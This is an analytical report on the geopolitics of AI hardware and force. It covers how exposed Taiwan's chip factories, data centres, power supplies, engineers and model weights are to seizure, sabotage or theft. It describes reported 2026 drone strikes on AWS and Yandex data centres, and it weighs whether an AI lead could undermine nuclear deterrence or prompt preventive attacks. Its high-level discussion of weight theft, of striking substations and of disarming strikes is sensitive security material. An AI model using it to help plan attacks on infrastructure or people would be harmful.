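| Data centre | Yes, unless the defenders wreck it | It contains few secrets | Easily | One to three years |
| Electricity supply | Yes | Not applicable | Easily | Months to several years |
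| Model weights | Yes, by copying the file | In hours or days | Only by finding every copy | Months of new training |
| Skilled people | Some of them | By hiring them | By killing them | Years |

### Could China capture Taiwan's chip factories?

Most factories for advanced chips are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the AI chips that Nvidia and most of its American competitors design.

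Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depends on which chips count as advanced. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips of the time. TrendForce, a market research firm, includes somewhat older chips, and in 2023 it put Taiwan's share at 68% and expected it to fall to about 60% by 2027. TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, so the 90% that politicians often quote is probably a little out of date. But no other country could replace the output of Taiwan's factories within a few years.

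Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but his claim is plausible. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and its engineers help to maintain them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the machines remotely. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmaking requires. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a war could cut off the factories' electricity before soldiers reached them.

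A captured chip factory with slightly impure chemicals or badly adjusted machines could make almost no usable chips, because an advanced chip takes roughly 1,000 steps to make and small faults add up. Suppose that a chip works only if every step succeeds, and that steps fail independently. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work. At 99.9%, only 37% work, and at 99.5%, fewer than 1% do.

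China would still gain something from a captured factory, because its engineers could study the machines, and older production lines that need fewer foreign parts might restart sooner. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese government-backed research centre, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. A captured factory would become more useful if China learned to make the equipment itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

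### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. China would hesitate to invade because its own manufacturers need Taiwanese chips, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan because American companies need those chips too. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 article.

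Both parts of the shield could weaken. The United States will depend less on Taiwanese chips as TSMC and its competitors build factories there, and China will depend less on them as it makes more of its own. The shield also does little to deter a government that wants Taiwan for political reasons. Beijing claimed the island for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and might accept losing the factories if it gained unification.

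*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, and plan to evacuate the engineers. China would then conquer an island that had lost its most valuable industry, and would lose its own supply of chips.

A threat like this is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy when the island most needed help. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism to make it more credible. But in 2023, when an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities. The threat may also be unnecessary. If the factories would stop after an invasion anyway, blowing them up would add little to the losses China already expects.

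### Who would gain if the factories stopped?

McKinney and Harris assume that China would rather have Taiwan's chip factories working than destroyed, but a state losing the AI race might prefer them destroyed. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that cutting China off from Taiwan's advanced chips reduces what China would lose if the factories were gone.

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of compute and adds 60 a year, 50 of which depend on factories in Taiwan. Its rival has 15 units and adds 6 a year from its own factories. The leader starts with 6.7 times as much compute as the rival. The table shows their positions three years later.

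| What happens | Leader's compute | Rival's compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 280 | 33 | 8.5 times |
| Taiwan's factories stop | 130 | 33 | 3.9 times |
| Taiwan's factories stop and the war halves the rival's own production | 130 | 24 | 5.4 times |

The rival gains ground in both wars without capturing any chips. It would not need to invade, since missiles or a blockade could stop the factories. Threatening to destroy TSMC does not deter a government that wants the factories stopped, because carrying out the threat would stop them.

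But the rival is still far behind in every row. The leader's existing chips would keep running, and it could use them to design better software while the supply of new chips was interrupted. China would also suffer more economic damage. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by about 17% in the first year and that of the United States by about 7%. China would be accepting a large economic loss to narrow the gap in compute. A government might do that if it thought AI was about to determine which country dominated the other, but otherwise the exchange looks very poor.

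### Taking chips and power stations

Chips are the easiest hardware to seize, because soldiers can load them on to lorries. In October 2026 the Russian internet company Yandex moved three supercomputers to new sites after Ukrainian drone attacks, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). An occupying army could do the same with captured machines. Running them would require spare parts and engineers, but much less outside help than running a chip factory.

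The number of chips a state could seize is small compared with what a leading AI power owns. A captured data centre with 100,000 chips would be valuable, but the United States has more than five million. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a state that could not make its own would have to keep seizing more.

A data centre is worth much less without its chips, although an occupier with its own chips could use the building, cooling equipment and power connection. The defenders would probably have time to erase the disks and damage the servers before leaving.

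A captured power station can be of little use even if it is intact. Russian troops took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in March 2022 with its six reactors intact, but by September all six had stopped generating because of the fighting nearby. Destroying a power supply is simpler. Data centres usually have enough generator fuel for a day or two, and a large transformer can take more than two years to replace. An attacker who hit a substation could therefore make thousands of expensive chips unusable without damaging them.

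### Hiring, kidnapping and killing engineers

A conqueror can take engineers by force, as the Soviet Union did with more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946, but hiring them often achieves more. Liang Mong-song, once a senior TSMC researcher, brought years of experience to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC when he joined in 2017, and he led its development of more advanced processes.

A state can also try to deny a rival its experts, as Israel did when it killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Killing researchers would probably work less well against a large AI industry, which has thousands of them and publishes part of what they learn. But a few people may know things about chipmaking or training that their colleagues would need a long time to rediscover.

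### Stealing the model instead

Model weights offer a thief the best return. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The developer may have spent months and hundreds of millions of dollars training the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory that holds model weights, including bribing employees, breaking into the network and tampering with hardware before delivery. It concludes that no laboratory could yet reliably stop a determined effort by one of the most capable states. A competitor may not need the weights, because it can reproduce part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek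 had done this with OpenAI's models.

A state that wants its own advanced AI largely doesn't need force, because stealing a model costs far less than an invasion. But a thief with a tenth as much compute as the victim can run only about a tenth as many copies. The victim can also use its extra compute to train a better model, so the stolen one may be out of date within months.

A government that fears what a rival will do with advanced AI gains little from a copy of the model, unless having the same capability restores the balance between them. To stop the rival, it has to attack the computers, because deleting one copy of the weights achieves nothing if the developer has others.

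### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Until 2026, attacks on computers that run AI were mostly hypothetical. On 1 March, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* calls the UAE strikes the first deliberate attack on large data centres in a war, and says it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Smaller sites had been attacked before. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion.

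The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that the attack disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing, but only in the region. Chan adds that Amazon had designed its security there, including guards, fences and cameras, to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not stop them all. This separation protected customers at first, but the attacks continued. Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline.

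Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS concluded in September, six months after the first strikes, that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

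Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attacks, said in April that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, the IRGC also described an April attack as a response to the killing of Iranians, and Iran's Tasnim News Agency reported a warning that American companies would be "punished much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued.

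Iran's unconfirmed claims include an April strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and a July missile attack that the IRGC said had destroyed the core of Amazon's site in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC called the July attack retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. AWS's public status page did not mention the attack at the time.

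### Data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a broad attack on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. Its defence ministry said that the sites processed intelligence or provided internet connections for the Ukrainian army. The targets also included ordinary commercial companies. On 23 September a strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in twenty lost service, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker tells the story in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*

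Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on three Yandex data centres in four days. Татар-информ's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* gives the condition of each and its size, measured by how much electricity it can draw.

| Date | Site | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | About 12 megawatts | Completely out of action |
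| 9 October | Kaluga | 63 megawatts | Partly out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir | About 40 megawatts | Stopped working |

Yandex provides Russians with search, maps, payments, taxis and food delivery, and rents computing to other companies, so the effects spread quickly. After the first strike, hundreds of websites had problems, including those of banks and Russian Railways. After the third, customers of Yandex's payment service could not check their balances or transfer money. Taxis, deliveries and other city services returned on 19 October, and the payment service had recovered its main functions by the end of the month, according to Эксперт's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*. In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost. It also withdrew its financial forecasts for the year.

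The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI, because the machines use American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Yandex later said that all three had escaped damage, but it has customers to reassure and gave no date for restarting the machines. Even if they are undamaged, they cannot train models while engineers move them.

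President Volodymyr Zelensky described the attacks as retaliation. "They keep hitting our data centers — we responded to them," he told reporters, as quoted in Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia*. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes them as retaliation. Politico reported a more military aim, to disrupt Russian planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

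Later in October Ukraine attacked a data centre in Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said its services were running normally. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the site was still under construction, which may explain the lack of disruption.

The retaliation did not stop Russia. On the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The defence ministry said the centre helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). When CNews published its report, it was not known how badly the centre was damaged or whether it could be repaired.

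### Why some services recovered and others did not

Yandex restored its taxi service within eleven days of the first strike, while Amazon's Bahrain region was still out of service half a year after the second zone failed. The cases are not directly comparable, because Iran hit Bahrain repeatedly and Amazon had less reason to rebuild there while the danger lasted. In both cases, customers recovered fastest when they had backups or could move to computers elsewhere. Ukraine has a similar advantage because many of its services run on foreign clouds. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* contrasts this with Russia, which has cut itself off from Western providers and has no ally that could easily replace them.

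A developer training a frontier model might recover more slowly than a bank or a taxi service, which can often run on spare servers of almost any kind. Training needs thousands of advanced chips with fast connections between them, and the developer would probably already be using all the chips it had.

Owners have begun to protect their buildings. The UAE is considering dispersed and underground sites for a major AI campus, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Russia's digital ministry has recommended nets, jammers, camouflage and underground construction. An investor quoted in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* expects such protection to add 5% to 10% to a site's cost, compared with a possible loss of 87% in an attack. If the protection always worked, spending the full 10%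 would be worthwhile if the chance of a successful strike exceeded about 11%. If it stopped only half the strikes, the threshold would be about 23%.

### Attacks in wars about other things

None of these attacks started a war. Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than four years before either side hit the other's data centres on this scale, and Iran attacked Amazon in retaliation for a military campaign against Iran. Governments can lie about their motives, but their targets also suggest that the AI race wasn't the reason for the attacks. Russia hit telecommunications companies and a bank's data centre in the same campaign, and hit warehouses on the same night as the data centre in Dnipro. Ukraine disrupted payments far more than AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind the leaders.

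Iran's threat against Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus, came closer to an attack on advanced AI. But Iran was threatening American interests within its range during a war over other matters, and it had no leading AI industry of its own that could benefit.

The attacks show that large data centres are exposed and that states at war regard them as targets. A drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can disable an immovable building worth hundreds of millions. The law is more restrictive than this practice. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war quoted by UA.News, explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI could meet that test, so more of them may qualify as armed forces use more AI.

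How far this vulnerability extends to the United States and China is less certain. Iran and Ukraine could reach their targets with cheap drones launched from their own territory. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia would need long-range missiles, a cyberattack or saboteurs inside the country, and the United States might mistake a missile for the start of a nuclear war. The Gulf campuses that American companies are building, and the factories in Taiwan, are much easier to reach.

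## How does deterrence work, and would it survive an AI lead?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a large attack by either on the other's AI industry could lead to nuclear retaliation. That risk should deter an attack, unless a lead in AI let one side disarm the other.

### What a threat needs

To deter a rival, a state needs the means to carry out its threat. The rival also has to know what would trigger the threat and believe the state would follow through. Theorists call these conditions capability, communication and credibility.

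Credibility is often the hardest part of deterrence to establish. Soviet leaders knew that the United States could destroy Moscow, but they could doubt that a president would risk New York to defend West Berlin. Schelling pointed out that the few thousand American soldiers in Berlin made the commitment more believable, because a president could hardly have ignored their deaths even though they could not have held the city.

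A threat also needs an assurance. In Schelling's example, a warning to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if people believe they will be safe standing still. This could be a problem for a state with a large lead in AI, because its rivals may believe its threats but not its promises to hold back if they comply.

Schelling called threats meant to make someone act "compellence", and thought it was usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by announcing its condition and waiting, and a rival that holds back can claim it never planned to attack. Compellence requires a deadline, and the target has to give way in public, perhaps expecting further demands. So the United States would probably find it easier to deter China from striking an American data centre than to make China close one of its own.

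### The attacker's calculation

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder listed what a potential attacker weighs: the value of its goal, its chance of success, the cost of each possible response and the likelihood of each response. In a simplified version, a threat deters an attack if

p·G − q·R < N.

The attacker succeeds with probability p and gains G. The defender retaliates with probability q, causing the attacker a loss of R. Leaving things alone is worth N to the attacker, and N is negative if the attacker expects its position to worsen while it waits. Denial lowers p, punishment raises q or R, and reassurance raises N.

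Suppose a state is considering a strike on a rival's data centres. Success would be worth 50, and there is an even chance of retaliation, which would mean a loss of 60. The strike's actual chance of success is 40%.

| What the state believes | p | N | Expected value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds, no fear of the future | 0.4 | 0 | −10 | Holds back |
| Too optimistic about the strike | 0.8 | 0 | +10 | Attacks |
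| Correct odds, fears the rival's AI lead | 0.4 | −20 | −10 | Attacks |
| Same, but the rival offers a believable reassurance | 0.4 | −5 | −10 | Holds back |

The overconfident state attacks and loses 10 on average, because its belief does not change the real odds. The fearful state expects to lose 10 by attacking, but prefers that to losing 20 by waiting.

### The nuclear revolution

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm on the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while its own army is losing. It needs a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate even after the enemy attacks first.

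In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons changed deterrence. The country has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Its nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion by itself, whereas it would otherwise need a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family give up its own.

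Fearon compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war. If staying in power is worth 500 to Kim Jong Un, he will accept up to a 50% risk of war. If removing him is worth 20 to the United States, it will accept at most a 2% risk. Kim can accept more risk than a far stronger opponent because he has more at stake.

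Nuclear deterrence gives less protection to things a state values less. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Ukraine. They expect a country with a large AI lead to win more of these conventional wars on other countries' territory.

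### Why AGI might not undo it

Fearon argues that AGI would probably not free one great power from the threat of another's nuclear weapons. That would require AGI to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success without data from real attempts.

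The defender can also make the attack harder, often with simple methods. If a general tossed a coin in private to choose between plans, no computer could predict the choice. A navy could choose patrol routes in the same way. Decoys increase the number of apparent targets. If new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

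Cyberattacks might cut the links between leaders and their weapons, but probably only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored the links. States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if Britain no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

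Missile defence is similarly difficult because an attacker can release cheap decoys alongside its warheads or use missiles that change course in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance.

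Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders or officers. His argument assumes that superintelligence would still face limits of physics, information and organisation. The physical limits are well established, but it is much less certain how much an AI could infer from incomplete information.

### Could a computer find every launcher?

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the stronger claim in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that some of the problems an attacker would have to solve are beyond any computer. According to Fearon's summary, a disarming strike depends on sensor fusion, or combining readings from many sensors into one picture, and missing information and complexity could make this intractable even for a quantum computer.

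Tracking identical vehicles shows how quickly such problems grow. Suppose a satellite photographs ten trucks, loses them under cloud, and later photographs ten trucks again. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the first photograph to those in the second. With twenty trucks, there are more than two quintillion. Good software does not have to check every match, but extra sensors, decoys and gaps in coverage make the problem harder.

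Geist also thinks AI can help the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, singles out his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to confuse an enemy about what is happening. If both sides had good AI, one could use it to find launchers while the other used it to create convincing decoys.

A problem that is impossible to solve perfectly may still have a good approximate solution. That would be enough for many military tasks, but probably not for finding an enemy's nuclear-armed submarines, since a single missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Winter-Levy agrees that finding them all is extremely hard but isn't sure that it is impossible for any computer.

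### The case for a disarming strike

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that AI rivals deter one another with threats of sabotage. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, they think superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains in more detail how this might happen. His argument contradicts Fearon's conclusion, though he does not mention Fearon. He thinks the cost of the weapons and sensors needed for such a strike has protected nuclear forces more than physics has, and that AI could cut that cost about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

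He imagines the leading country building several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the faint surface wakes of submarines. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. Cyberattacks would confuse the rival's warning systems, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

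These measures are much more dangerous together than separately. The table uses invented percentages to show an attack on 100 launchers with one missile each, assuming each success or failure is independent of the others.

| Launchers destroyed before firing | Surviving missiles intercepted | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.6% | 5 |
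| None | 90% | Almost zero | 10 |
| 95% | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 50% | Almost zero | 10 |

An impressive strike or shield alone still lets several missiles through, but the two together might stop them all. In the last row, decoys and better hiding places have reduced both success rates, and the attacker could lose ten cities. The attacker would not know which row applied. Failures may also not be independent, because one software error could make the attacker miss a whole class of submarines.

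Some historical evidence suggests that hidden forces can become vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

Pimpale's argument depends heavily on costs. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. A hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's price, to $100,000, would reverse the advantage, but he predicts only a tenfold reduction, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

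Even a tenfold cost reduction may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research and administration made up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI eliminated those costs, the companies would still have to make production about 70% to 80% cheaper to reach a tenfold reduction. But he thinks much of the cost of production and components also comes from office work, which AI could do.

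Interceptors in orbit have the further disadvantage that most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, 1,600 would cost $160 million. They could also defend against a missile from elsewhere, but a rival could overwhelm them by launching many missiles at once from one place.

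Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going up and have years to respond, but they might not see a software breakthrough that suddenly let the leader find their launchers in data it already had. Pruet and colleagues mention another advance that could begin in a laboratory, where AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These could make sensitive magnetic detectors more practical for finding submarines, though nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods in which one side was ahead and the other had not yet adapted, but they still expect testing, bureaucracy and fear of failure to delay a state that wanted to exploit its lead.

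### Is a partly successful strike worth anything?

Many scholars think a first strike that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would be useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American planners have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, in which losing two cities is much better than losing twenty.

This matters for threats as well as for war. In the earlier auction, the United States would accept at most a 2% risk of nuclear war to remove Kim. If better weapons and defences cut its losses in such a war from 1,000 to 100, it would accept a risk of up to 20%. Kim would still accept a higher risk, but he might not in a dispute over something he valued less. An AI lead could therefore give a state some bargaining power even if the state could not disarm its rival completely.

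### Coercion without invasion

A country that leads in AI might stay below the nuclear threshold. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a strategy of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, backed by overwhelming conventional forces, propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry. Over time the rival could lose most of its influence with its missiles still intact. The post cites as a precedent the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of competing with a richer opponent, although nobody had defeated its army.

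The strategy is risky because the leading state has to guess which demand will make its rival escalate. Politicians' decisions to escalate can depend on pride, domestic politics or a mistaken fear of losing power. The record of coercing nuclear states is also poor. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it concede on the issues that matter most to it.

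The post concludes that nuclear weapons mainly provide time. China could use that time to build better AI and safer nuclear forces, so the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. Russia has little AI industry with which to catch up, and smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade. All these countries could therefore continue to deter invasion while becoming less able to resist other kinds of pressure.

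### Arms races and fear in a crisis

Fearon thinks states could restore a weakened second strike by building more warheads, changing how they deploy them, or loosening control over their use, but he concedes that these steps could be dangerous. Leaders probably would not launch a planned first strike just because AI had improved the odds. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first and so might strike before it loses its weapons.

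Several ways to protect nuclear forces also make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of its leaders being assassinated by drone might let more people order a launch, or copy the Soviet automatic launch system. Mobile launchers that drive faster are harder to find, but they crash more often.

According to Horowitz (2026), the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less they will probably use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. If so, a state that fell behind in AI and doubted it could retaliate would be more tempted to automate its nuclear forces, even if its AI was less reliable than its rival's.

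### What follows for force over AI

If nuclear deterrence holds, a rival's lead in AI is less frightening. The country that is behind may lose markets, influence and wars far from home, but it can still protect its own territory, so it has less reason to attack preventively. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would also be very dangerous, because the rival could respond with nuclear weapons if it thought its survival was at stake.

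That protection is weaker against small attacks. Snyder argued in 1965 that when both sides feel sure neither will start a nuclear war, they may be freer to fight smaller wars. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation might prevent a missile attack on a hundred American data centres without preventing sabotage of one. Nuclear deterrence also does little to protect AI facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, unless a nuclear power is willing to risk war over them.

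Leaders who feared for their nuclear forces might attack despite the danger. Even an attack meant only to slow a rival's AI could look like the start of a disarming strike, especially if it included cyberattacks on networks that the rival's nuclear forces used. The rival might have only minutes to decide which kind of attack it was.

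## Would a state attack to keep or prevent an AI monopoly?

Fear of nuclear retaliation gives the United States and China a strong reason not to attack each other's AI industries. A government might still consider attacking if a rival were about to build AGI first, or if it had AGI and a rival were about to catch up. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of a RAND paper, concerns how American and Chinese leaders would respond in each situation if they thought losing the race would be a dire threat to their countries.

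### The RAND study

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked what political effects AGI would have if engineers built it. After working through three scenarios, they concluded that war is unlikely, but they thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this comparison to preventive attacks rather than preventive war. An attack does not always start a war, since the victim may choose not to respond.

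Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables of the study's framework in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Variable | An attack is more likely if leaders believe that |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The rival will soon be much stronger and will stay stronger |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Destroying a few sites would delay the rival for years |
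| Cost of an attack | The rival would not retaliate, or could do little harm |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

A government that expects a large shift in power may still decide not to attack if it has no good way to stop the shift. In Fearon's model, a large enough shift leads to a preventive war because the declining state can always fight. Burdette and Demelash also ask whether fighting would stop the shift.

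### Which beliefs raise the risk?

According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the first country to develop AGI will keep its advantage.

Each belief removes a reason to wait. A government that held none of them could rely on its nuclear weapons for protection and expect to catch up.

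Clark warns that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI could become might help those leaders prepare for it, but might also make them more willing to attack.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence or experience of it. Such disbelief would make preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Leaders might change their minds if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating pace. Rendall and colleagues think governments might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

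In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. The Soviet Union then withdrew its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that a government may accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power, and that two governments can reach a deal even under that risk.

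A state that feared a rival's AI would also have to decide when to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning the end of Communist Party rule or of China's status as a great power. But it points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. Its advantage would depend on the gap in capabilities, which could grow quickly once AI took over AI research. A government that waited for proof of a decisive gap might find the leader too strong to stop, but attacking earlier would mean acting on a guess.

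Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed the sabotage-based deterrence regime called MAIM, among those who think such a war most likely.

### Why keeping a monopoly might be a stronger motive

A state that already has AGI may have better weapons and intelligence for an attack than a state that is behind and trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. This could explain the study's finding that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

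The table applies Snyder's calculation from the previous section to invented numbers. A state attacks if p·G − q·R is greater than N.

| Attack | Chance of success (p) | Gain (G) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Loss (R) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting (N) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower strikes a leader close to AGI | 0.3 | 50 | 0.6 | 60 | −21 | −15 | Holds back |
| Leader with AGI strikes a weak follower | 0.7 | 30 | 0.2 | 60 | +9 | −5 | Attacks |
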